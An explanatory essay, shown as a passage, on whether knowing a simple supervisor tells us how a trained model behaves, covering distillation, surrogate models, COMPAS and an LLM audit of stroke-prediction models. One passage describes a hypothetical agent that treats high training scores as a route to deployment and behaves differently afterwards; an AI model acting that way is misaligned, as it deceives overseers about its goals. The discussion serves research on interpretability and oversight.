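# Does a transparent supervisor make the model it trains easier to understand?

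## What knowing the supervisor could and could not tell us

In machine learning, supervision means training a model on labels, scores or rewards that come from outside it. Their source is the *supervisor*, which may be a person, a rule, a text or another model, and the model being trained is the *student*. Supervisors are often far simpler than their students. For example, developers train large neural networks on labels from small ones, on scores from word lists and on written marking schemes. Some supervisors are *transparent*, which means that a person can read and follow all of their working. Students almost never are. Developers choose a training procedure, which then sets the network's weights, millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read and follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of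 networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

If we can't read the student but its supervisor is a page of plain text, we might learn something reliable about the student by reading that page instead.

Suppose an engineer writes a rule that marks a message as spam if it contains "wire transfer", "you have won" or "act now". She runs the rule over a million old messages and trains a neural network on the resulting labels, hoping that the network will learn what the marked messages have in common and catch spam that avoids her three phrases. The rule is the supervisor, which takes a few seconds to read, and the network is the student.

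### How labels and rewards change a model

For each message, the network outputs a probability that the message is spam. A loss function measures the mismatch between this output and the rule's label, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the label is "spam", an output of 0.3 gives a loss of about 1.2, and an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. The training algorithm uses calculus to find the direction of change in each weight that would lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step that way. It repeats this over the million messages, usually many times. The network gets only the text of each message and a one-bit label, with nothing to identify the three phrases as ones to look for.

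Training on rewards does not require a correct answer. The student produces an output, such as a reply to a customer, the supervisor scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what such training favours, describes this as selection among the computations inside the model. The reward depends on what the model does, so if grabbing trash when it is nearby earns a high reward, training strengthens whichever circuits led to the grab.

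### Three things "understanding a model" can mean

Someone who claims to understand the spam network might mean that they can predict which messages it will flag. They might mean that they know which parts of a message affect its output, which they could test by deleting the sender's address and checking whether the spam probability changes. Or they might mean that they know the mechanism, the steps the network computes to get from message to output.

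In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) turn each of these into a comparison between two models. They check whether the models' outputs rise and fall together over a dataset, whether deleting the same sentence shifts both outputs alike (*attribution fidelity*), and whether that deletion changes their internal states alike (*mechanistic fidelity*). Passing one check does not guarantee passing the next, and in their tests language models that agreed on an answer often disagreed about which sentences mattered. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may also run very different computations, one robust and the other relying on a brittle shortcut. If every "act now" message in the engineer's archive came from a free webmail address, a network that relied on the address would classify all of those messages the same way as a network that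 relied on the phrase.

The engineer understands her rule in all three senses. Training hands on only its outputs.

### Agreement, and on which inputs

*Prediction fidelity* is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which two models give the same output. The distribution specifies a population of inputs and how often each kind appears. This definition comes from research on model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers to queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measure fidelity as label agreement over a target distribution in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. (The Chlenski paper uses the same name for a squared correlation between two models' log-odds, so its figures are not shares of agreement.) Fidelity differs from accuracy because a student with perfect fidelity also reproduces the rule's mistakes, such as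 wrongly flagging a charity's raffle newsletter.

Fidelity needs to be reported for a stated distribution because a simplified model can match the original closely on some inputs and poorly on others, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to predict closing brackets in strings built from twenty bracket types. They then made simplified versions, for instance by compressing the internal quantities that steer the model's attention into four dimensions. On strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, the simplified and original models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably.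 A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested strings.

Two models can also agree often without either having learned from the other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three models trained independently, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70% because both are often right. To control for this, they train a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher, and credit the first student with copying only where it matches its teacher better than the second student matches that same teacher.

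### Two directions of fit

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque models intelligible, has long paired simple models with opaque ones, but the fitting usually runs the opposite way. A bank with an unreadable credit model might fit a small decision tree to its outputs and show the tree to a regulator. The tree is a *surrogate*, a model that people study in place of another. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write both procedures as nearly the same optimisation problem. Supervised learning looks for the model *h* that minimises the average of

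S(h(x), y)

over the training inputs, where *x* is an input, *y* its label and *S* a measure of error. Surrogate fitting looks, among readable models only, for the *w* that minimises the average of

S(w(x), b(x)),

where *b* is the opaque model. Let the labels *y* come from a simple rule, and the first problem is the second with the roles exchanged. The opaque model now does the adjusting and the simple one stays fixed.

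The exchange makes a perfect score weaker evidence in supervision than it would be for a surrogate, even though the formulas look alike. A three-level tree cannot imitate a complicated credit model everywhere, so some error usually remains, and that error shows that the tree is an imperfect copy. A large network, however, can often match a three-phrase rule on every training message and still do almost anything on other messages.

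Either way, the score is an average over sampled inputs, and no general method turns such a score into a guarantee. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard even with access to both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also construct small networks whose output is nonzero on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With 256 possible values per input and a network nine units wide, that fraction can be as small as one in 17 million, and someone who can only query the network may need about 17 million queries to find such an input. These are worst cases, and the networks people actually train may be easier to check.

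### The identical-signal argument

Suppose the engineer replaces her rule with a huge, unreadable network that gives the same label to each of the million messages, and changes nothing else. The training algorithm uses the messages, the labels, the student's starting weights and some random choices, such as the order of the messages. The supervisor affects training only through its labels, which have not changed. Every update is therefore the same as before, and the student ends up with the same weights whether the supervisor is readable or not.

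With rewards, the argument needs one more step, because the supervisor scores what the student produces. If two students start out identical and the random choices are the same, their first outputs are the same. Supervisors that give the same scores then cause the same update, so the students are still identical when they produce the next batch.

This holds when all else is equal, which takes work to ensure. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language-model training run designed to be exactly replayable, which required bitwise reproducible operations and the same tokens in the same order. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports pairs of runs that ended in bit-identical weights when every source of randomness was fixed. Ordinary runs are less tightly controlled, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that reproducibility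 does not mean every run on graphics processors comes out bit-identical. For everyday training, then, the claim is about the range of students that a procedure tends to produce, which is the same for supervisors with identical signals.

Knowing the engineer's rule does not tell us how the student will label messages unlike those in the archive. Suppose all million messages are in English, and compare the engineer's rule with a second one that flags the same phrases and also flags everything in any other language. The two rules give identical labels on the archive, so they produce the same student. They disagree on an innocent message in Portuguese, but the student will give that message the same label whichever rule the engineer used, so it can match only one of them.

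Transparency can therefore matter in only two ways. First, it may help people predict the student. Someone who reads the rule can work out its label for any message, notice the raffle newsletter before training starts, and see which distinctions the rule cannot draw. This may help them make better guesses about the student, and researchers could measure the improvement directly as a *prediction gain*, the rise in a predictor's accuracy when it is also given the supervisor. Second, transparency may make the labels simpler. A supervisor short enough to read can draw only the distinctions that a short text can express, so its labels may follow a simpler pattern than a person's would. Simpler patterns may produce more predictable students, but they may also be cruder and easier to exploit. Either effect would come from the simplicity of the labels, so an opaque supervisor that gave the same labels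 would have the same effect.

"Identical" has to mean identical to the training algorithm, which is a stricter standard than looking the same to a reader. In subliminal learning, a model prompted to be obsessed with cats continues number sequences, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes favours cats too, though the data never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect, in its title, to a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, so the effect may be narrower than it first seemed. Still, a reader could have inspected every number without detecting the preference. A transparent supervisor has a real advantage of the first kind here, because a list of three phrases has no such preference to pass on.

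### The case for carry-over and the case against it

We might expect understanding of the supervisor to carry over to the student because training pushes the student towards the supervisor's signal and towards nothing else that the developer specifies. Given enough examples, the student can come close to copying that signal. When Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit-recognising network on the outputs of another with the same architecture, the student matched its teacher on over 99% of test images. Other evidence suggests that shared training data makes even quite different models behave alike. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models' predictions can correlate highly with those of much larger ones, including on two reasoning tests where the small models did no better than guessing. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer,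 Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in their random seed, and found that the larger ones became more similar again late in training after diverging early on. If larger students depend less on chance and more on the signal, then knowing the signal should tell us more about them than about smaller ones.

These results are about outputs, though, and mostly on familiar kinds of input. Even on those inputs, students seldom match their teachers completely. On a harder image task, the Stanton students fell far short of 99% agreement, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement never reached 100%. Developers don't necessarily want a perfect match either. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how closely language-model students agree with their teachers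 and how well they perform. The engineer wanted her network to catch spam that her rule misses, and the rule does not describe that behaviour.

The case against carry-over is that the training signal leaves much of the model's behavior undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed. With the same supervisor and labels, the retrained models had nearly the same ordinary test scores, but in every application examined they differed on stress tests, which probe particular subgroups or altered inputs. The seed study also supports this case,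 since its smaller models never reconverged, and agreement was lower on rare words than on common ones.

Knowing the supervisor constrains the model's mechanism even less. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true". By enumerating its subnetworks, they found 85 that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each of these had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations as logic gates. Even with full access to the network's internals, they could not single out one account of how it works, and someone with only the labels has less evidence to work from. The network is very small, though, and the paper leaves open whether large models share the problem.

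For models trained on rewards, knowing the supervisor also doesn't settle what goals the model has. The behavioural-selection essay considers a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for high ratings from a scoring model. An agent would do well in this training if it wanted reward, if it pursued some distant goal and treated high scores as the way to reach deployment, or if it had a collection of habits, each suited to one kind of training task. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that such agents could act almost identically in training and very differently afterwards. This argument is about possible agents and is not based on an experiment, and the original essay acknowledges that current models stay closer to their earlier training than pure reward-maximising would suggest.

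The supervisor's text also leaves out that earlier training. The spam network started from random weights, but a modern language model has already been trained on an enormous body of writing before any rubric or reward is applied. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the model learns to simulate many characters during this earlier training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the same rubric could bring out different characters in two models first trained on different text, and studying the rubric more closely would not reveal which character each model would adopt.

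## Simple stand-ins for opaque risk scores: COMPAS and clinical models

Explainable AI offers the most favourable test of whether we can learn about an opaque model from a readable one, because people build the readable model for that purpose and adjust it until it matches the opaque one as closely as a simple model can.

The procedure needs no access to the opaque model's internals. An analyst collects or invents some inputs, runs the opaque model on them and records its outputs. She then trains a decision tree or a linear model to predict those outputs from the inputs. Finally, she measures how often the two models agree on new inputs. She uses new inputs because a large enough tree can memorise its training inputs.

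### Growing a tree from a network's answers

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests that ends in a label. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms divide the training data at every test, so the lower tests are based on only a few examples. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* addressed this shortage with TREPAN, an algorithm that can use a neural network to label as many extra examples as needed.

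TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's outputs, and estimates how the values of each input feature are distributed. To choose where to extend the tree, it multiplies the share of inputs that arrive at each endpoint by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree, and picks the endpoint with the largest product. It then generates examples that satisfy every test on the path to that endpoint, and has the network label them. Once it has at least 1,000 examples, old and new, it chooses the test that best separates the network's classes. A test can combine several conditions, as in "at least two of these three conditions hold". TREPAN stops splitting an endpoint when it can conclude with about 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs arriving there get the same label, and in these experiments it stopped growing the tree at 15 tests.

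On four datasets, covering heart disease, votes in Congress and two DNA problems, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases and were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a tree from the standard C4.5 algorithm 71.0%. So much of what the network had learned fit into a dozen readable tests. On one of the DNA problems, the tree matched the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matched the network it was supposed to describe (85.7%).

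Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, changed how the invented examples are drawn. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which can produce odd combinations. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs, so that features that go together in the data tend to go together in the samples. The tree starts as a single endpoint. For each endpoint the algorithm draws new inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies the tests so far, labels them with the opaque model *f*, and scores every possible split by how far it reduces

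(1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) · Pr[C],

where *C* stands for the tests on the path and the sum runs over the labels *y*. The quantity is zero when *f* gives every input there the same label, and largest when the labels are evenly mixed and many inputs arrive. The algorithm makes the split with the greatest reduction and repeats until the tree reaches a chosen size.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the result converges on the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantee covers only the sampling, and the ideal tree could still disagree with *f* because it is small. The sampling also made the trees vary in practice. When they extracted ten trees from one diabetes model and compared them pair by pair, an average of 67% of the corresponding tests were identical at 20,000 samples, against 25% for an older method. An analyst who ran the procedure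 twice on that model would get two trees that differed, on average, in about a third of their tests.

They also tested whether people could use the trees. Forty-six graduate students answered questions about a tree or a rule list that approximated the diabetes model, and did better with the tree. When asked which part of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the list. A more telling test compared the correct answers with the diabetes model itself. All four correct answers from the tree were also true of the model, as were three of the four from the list. Four questions are very few, but hardly any studies make this comparison.

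Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree also put those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, at low risk of diabetes. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed that the pattern was in both the original model and the data. A hospital that used the model to direct preventive care could have withdrawn that care from the people who were benefiting from it.

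### Explaining one case at a time

These trees are *global* surrogates, meant to describe the whole model. A *local* surrogate approximates the model only around one input, such as a single loan application. LIME produces local surrogates. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the common procedure, which is to generate inputs near the one of interest, label them with the opaque model, optionally give closer inputs more weight, and fit a simple model to the labelled inputs.

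They describe the choice as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, where coverage is the size of the region the surrogate describes. Shrinking the region lets a simpler model reach the same fidelity, or an equally simple model reach higher fidelity. But the explanation then applies to fewer cases, and at the extreme only to the one being explained.

The size of the region can also change the explanation. In one of their examples, a neural network separates two interlocking crescents of points, and a linear surrogate approximates the network around a single point. The surrogate gives the first feature a positive weight when the region is wide and a negative weight when it is narrower. Whether that feature appears to push the prediction up or down therefore depends on a radius that the analyst chose.

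The score depends on the region too. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the disagreement *D* between a surrogate *g* and its target *f* as the average squared difference between their probabilities, and compares it with the disagreement of some trivial reference *r*:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

A skill of 1 means that the surrogate agrees perfectly with the model, and 0 means that it does no better than a reference prediction. Burger explained 50 inputs close to a network's decision boundary, using a constant probability as the reference. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 within a short distance of the inputs, where the raw disagreement was 0.1094 instead of 0.0536. Only 4.3% of the test points fell that close, so the overall score mostly measured how well the surrogate matched the network farther from the inputs.

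In a second experiment, Burger used the same opaque model throughout, a forest of decision trees trained on census records, and varied how the nearby inputs were generated. Shuffling feature values among real neighbours left the average disagreement between surrogate and model almost unchanged, between 0.00641 and 0.00658, but changed the feature with the largest weight in 16% to 20% of cases. Redrawing the sample alone changed it in 8%. Surrogates that match the same model about equally well can therefore identify different features as the main reason for its output, and the fidelity score gives no basis for choosing between them. LIME's own sampler changed the top feature in 90% of cases, but fidelity was also worse and the sampler differed in several ways at once.

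### What ProPublica inferred about COMPAS

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records.

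ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression that estimates the probability that COMPAS rated a defendant medium or high risk. The model adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. The features were race, age band, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend. Being black had a weight of 0.477, from which ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. The 45% figure applies to the model's reference case, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. His fitted probability of a higher score is 17.9%, and changing only his race raises it to 25.9%. The same weight makes a smaller proportional difference for a defendant whose probability is already high.

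ProPublica's main article said that the test had "isolated the effect of race", though it also said that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the score. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias and alleged errors including "misspecified regression models".

Northpointe had an obvious interest in making this objection, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who opposes secret risk scores, made a similar one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that most models of reoffending use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the available data. A surrogate can therefore use race in their place. It may predict the score well and still give a reason, "because this person is black", that plays no part in the original calculation. Rudin would prefer to call such models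 summaries of predictions, because "explanation" implies that they show how the original works.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to find out what COMPAS uses. Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum in which age counts negatively. If that is right, people with the lowest possible value on everything else should fall on a straight line when their scores are plotted against age. In the Broward data, the lower edge of the plot bends, dropping by about 0.056 points per year of age until 33, by 0.032 until 50, and by 0.021 after that. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from the scores and trained several kinds of model to predict what remained, with and without race as a feature. The errors were nearly the same. For boosted decision trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without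 it. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are accounted for.

Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction is also a surrogate, and it has large gaps. They had no data for the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse. After accounting for age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in the score, so the missing questions may count for a lot. Some of them ask how hard it is to find a job, so the score could still track race through poverty. Rudin and colleagues raise this possibility and say that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

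Their criticism that ProPublica assumed the score falls in a straight line with age also doesn't quite fit the published regression, which sorts people into three age bands. But the bands have a similar weakness, because they treat a 26-year-old defendant and a 44-year-old one as the same age. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so some of the effect of age could still have shown up as an effect of race.

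ProPublica made part of its case without a surrogate model. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. This comparison uses only the scores and later arrests, so it holds regardless of any disagreement over the regression. Rudin and colleagues dispute what it means for fairness, because a model based on age alone is about as unequal by that measure. The regression could not establish why the scores showed this disparity, because a model with race and a model without it fit the scores almost equally well.

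### Is 90% agreement enough?

Rudin also argues that any explanation used alongside an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, even when the surrogate uses the right features. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the original, and nobody would need the opaque model. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a judge or doctor who doesn't know which cases it gets wrong has no good basis for trusting it in any individual case.

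Rudin recommends deploying a readable model in the first place. The CORELS algorithm, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced one for the Broward data. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on that data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

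The usual argument for post-hoc explanation, meaning explanation produced after training by a separate method, is that it preserves accuracy. Bastani and colleagues argue that deploying a readable model often reduces accuracy somewhat, so it can be better to keep the complex model and inspect an approximation of it. Rudin, writing later, replies that for tables of meaningful features the loss is usually small or absent, and objects to comparing modern networks with decades-old tree algorithms. The TREPAN results partly support both positions. The networks beat the ordinary trees on all four datasets, but on heart disease the extracted tree closed most of the accuracy gap, and a hospital could have used that tree in place of the network.

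COMPAS is a counterexample to Bastani and colleagues' further claim that a good enough approximation mirrors the computation of the original, if "computation" means the features used and the steps taken. It is easier to defend the surrogate as a source of claims about the opaque model, each of which an analyst can check by running that model, as Bastani and colleagues did with the nail infections. An analyst who can run the opaque model can also largely answer Rudin's question about which tenth is wrong, by running both models on a particular defendant or patient and seeing whether they agree. This does not show whether they agree for the same reason, and it does not help a defendant who cannot query the score.

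How much a surrogate can acceptably disagree with the original model depends on its use. Someone looking for faults in the model can tolerate fairly frequent errors, because each false lead requires one more query, but a parole board can't if it gives the surrogate's reason as the reason for its decision.

### Copying the answers and getting them right

Model extraction, which security researchers study as an attack, uses nearly the same procedure but doesn't require the copy to be readable. Jagielski and colleagues, summarizing earlier attacks, report that Tramèr and co-authors recovered decision trees exactly, and copied linear models and neural networks by training on their outputs.

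An attacker who copies a model to sell the service wants the copy to be accurate, even where the original is wrong. If the attacker instead plans to fool the original, the copy needs fidelity, which means matching the original even in its mistakes, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original.

In this setting the original model is the supervisor and the copy is its student, so extraction experiments test how far a known supervisor determines a student. Jagielski and colleagues used the original network to label pictures of clothing in ten categories, then trained copies on those labels. With different random seeds, the copies agreed with the original on an average of 93.4% of ordinary test images. Agreement rose only to 93.7% with the same starting weights and order of examples, when the only remaining variation came from small irregularities in the graphics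 processor's arithmetic.

Agreement was far lower on less ordinary inputs. Copies with different seeds matched the original on 67.1% of images altered to fool it and 60.2% of random-noise images, even though the attackers knew everything about how the original was trained and had its answers to copy. The 93% ceiling is specific to this setup. On photographs of house numbers, a better training method that also used unlabelled images reached 97.6%.

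A surrogate can also match a model's predictions closely and still miss the part of its behaviour that matters. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by R², was 0.92. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match. Against actual costs, the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67. The surrogate missed the small part of the network's behaviour that made it more accurate than a linear model.

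The size of that gap is odd, though. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same large sample, a fall from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that most of the network's remaining error was a linear function of the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's score to about 0.98, which seems too high for predictions of insurance bills. Some of the gap may come from the particular sample or training run.

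A second test, on Californian house prices, shows the same problem without that difficulty. Eshbaugh trained the network on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it on the richest and poorest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the richest tenth, even though the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the first and better in the second. The surrogate did better in the richest tenth because the network's errors nearly doubled there. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289.

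### A blinded audit of clinical models

Most of the experiments so far have no known correct answers to check their results against. For example, nobody outside Northpointe can look up how COMPAS uses age. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted faults in medical models and asked an auditor to find them, so its answers could be checked against the known faults.

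They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained eight clean models, four to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency at six months, using 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. The four models for each outcome were a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of boosted decision trees and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separately learned curve for each input and a few pairs of inputs.

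They made three flawed copies of each clean model, 24 in all. Each flaw changed the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the outcome happens and the probability that it doesn't. The first copy underestimated the log-odds by one unit for a subgroup, such as patients over 80 with a certain type of stroke. The second reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, made death look less likely. The third had a sudden jump of one unit at an arbitrary cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

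The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Yang did not tell it which models were flawed, and its only tool was a calculator that could also return the audited model's prediction for any patient it made up. It had to write a surrogate formula, list the model's problems in a form a program could check, and list any relationships in the model that a doctor would not expect. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, for 96 runs. Six more runs repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks with their weights available, bringing the total to 102.

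For comparison, the researchers fitted an analyst's surrogate with smooth curves for the continuous inputs. On patients enrolled later, GPT-6 Astra's formulas matched the audited models' log-odds with an average R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for the analyst's. But they had a median of 128 terms against 42, so part of the improvement may come from the extra terms. A 128-term formula is transparent in that a person could work through it, but no doctor will understand it at a glance. The neural networks were the hardest to describe, with an R² of 0.941. Giving the auditor the weights of the two clean networks raised the R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

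GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found 23 of the 24 faults and missed only the smallest of the reversals. A script that the researchers wrote found all 24, but they knew what kinds of fault to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, though its prompt named the three kinds of problem to report, which made its task easier than an audit where nobody knows what might be wrong.

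It also raised many false alarms. The 96 runs without access to weights produced 1,132 reports of problems, of which a program could check 1,089. Of those, 655 (60%) failed the check, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. A report of a jump or a subgroup passed only if the effect averaged at least 0.25 log-odds, so the researchers later examined what the failed reports had described.

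| Kind of problem reported | Reported | Could not be checked | Passed | Present but too small | True for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at a cut-off | 921 | 0 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Effect in the wrong direction | 156 | 43 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Misjudged subgroup | 55 | 0 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,132 | 43 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the reports that failed described small jumps in the two kinds of model built from decision trees, whose predictions move in steps anyway. In those cases GPT-6 Astra had described something real that hardly mattered. On the most generous count, the only false alarms are the 164 reports of things that were not found in the model at all, or 15% of the reports that could be checked. Wrong-direction claims passed least often (22 of the 113 that could be checked), and these are the reports that would most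 worry a doctor.

The order of the list helps when there is a fault to find, since the planted fault came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But a hospital doesn't know in advance whether its model has a serious fault, and the clean models got longer lists than the flawed ones, averaging 17.3 problems per run against 10.0. Of the 24 runs on clean models, 21 reported at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those runs and was not found in the model in 11. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it, which is the modest defence of surrogates with the checking automated.

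The unexpected relationships were meant to be true of patients, so the researchers checked them in patients enrolled later. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 across the clean models, and 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A plain statistical scan of the training data gave a shorter list, of which 28% held up. When the researchers first discarded relationships that failed in the training data, the rates were almost equal, at 33% for the language model and 30% for the scan. The formulas had described the models closely, including the noise that the models had learned from their training patients.

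## Open language models studied in place of closed ones

The surrogates in the COMPAS and stroke-trial work were fitted to the models they described. Researchers who study language models often use a surrogate that wasn't fitted to the model it stands in for. For example, OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's weights, so researchers who want to know how it reaches its answers examine the internals of a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1-8B, and hope that their findings also hold for GPT-4o. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured how far that hope is justified.

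Most methods for studying how a network works require access to its internal states. Customers of a closed model get only its text and, at best, the log-probabilities of the few most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). The GPT-5 and Claude families don't provide log-probabilities, so the study excludes both families.

### A hidden state seen through two probabilities

Suppose a model reads a passage about a bridge and has to say whether it is true that cyclists may cross. It gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.1, with the rest spread over other tokens. Its log-odds for "true" over "false" are

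ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false) = log(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 2.1.

A positive value favours "true", and a larger one favours it more strongly.

This number also gives some information about the model's internals. To score a token, the model multiplies its final internal state *z* by a fixed vector *u* for that token. It then subtracts the same constant from every score to get log-probabilities. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves

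ℓ(x) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v.

Two log-probabilities therefore locate the hidden state along one direction, *v*, although the rest of the state stays hidden. (The study also counts variants such as "True" and "TRUE", which makes the relation approximate.)

To find out which sentences matter, Chlenski and colleagues delete them one at a time (leave-one-out ablation) and record the change:

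Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the sentence).

This change is the sentence's *attribution*. If deleting "Cyclists may use the east lane" lowers the log-odds from 2.1 to 0.3, the sentence has an attribution of 1.8. A second model's log-odds might start at 2.0, barely change after that deletion, and drop by 1.7 when a sentence about the bridge's bicycle counter is deleted instead. The two models give the same answer about equally strongly, but they rely on different sentences.

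### Four measures of agreement

Each measure is a squared correlation, r², between numbers from a surrogate *S* and numbers from a target *T*. It equals 1 when one set of numbers is an exact linear function of the other. In the table, *m* is any internal measurement taken for each sentence.

| Measure | Formula | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T) | Log-probabilities from both models |
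| Attribution fidelity | r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T) | Log-probabilities from both models |
| Mechanistic fidelity | r²(m_S, m_T) | Internals of both models |
| Cross-level fidelity | r²(m_S, Δℓ_T) | Internals of the surrogate, log-probabilities from the target |

One internal measurement is attention, the set of weights that determine how much information a transformer takes from each earlier token. Two others come from splitting the attribution into factors:

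Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v).

Here ‖Δz‖ is how far the deletion moves the internal state, and the cosine measures how closely that movement lines up with *v*. A deletion can move the state far at right angles to *v* without changing the log-odds.

Studying an open model to explain a closed one relies on cross-level fidelity, because researchers look inside the open model to infer which sentences matter to the closed one.

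### Results from eleven models

The study compares 11 models in 55 pairs: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Chlenski and colleagues ran five of the models (the Qwens and Llama 3.1-8B) on their own hardware and could measure their internals. The main test was BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, with 3,270 prompts and 27,516 deletions. They repeated the comparisons on WinoGrande (filling in a blank), ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice reading questions).

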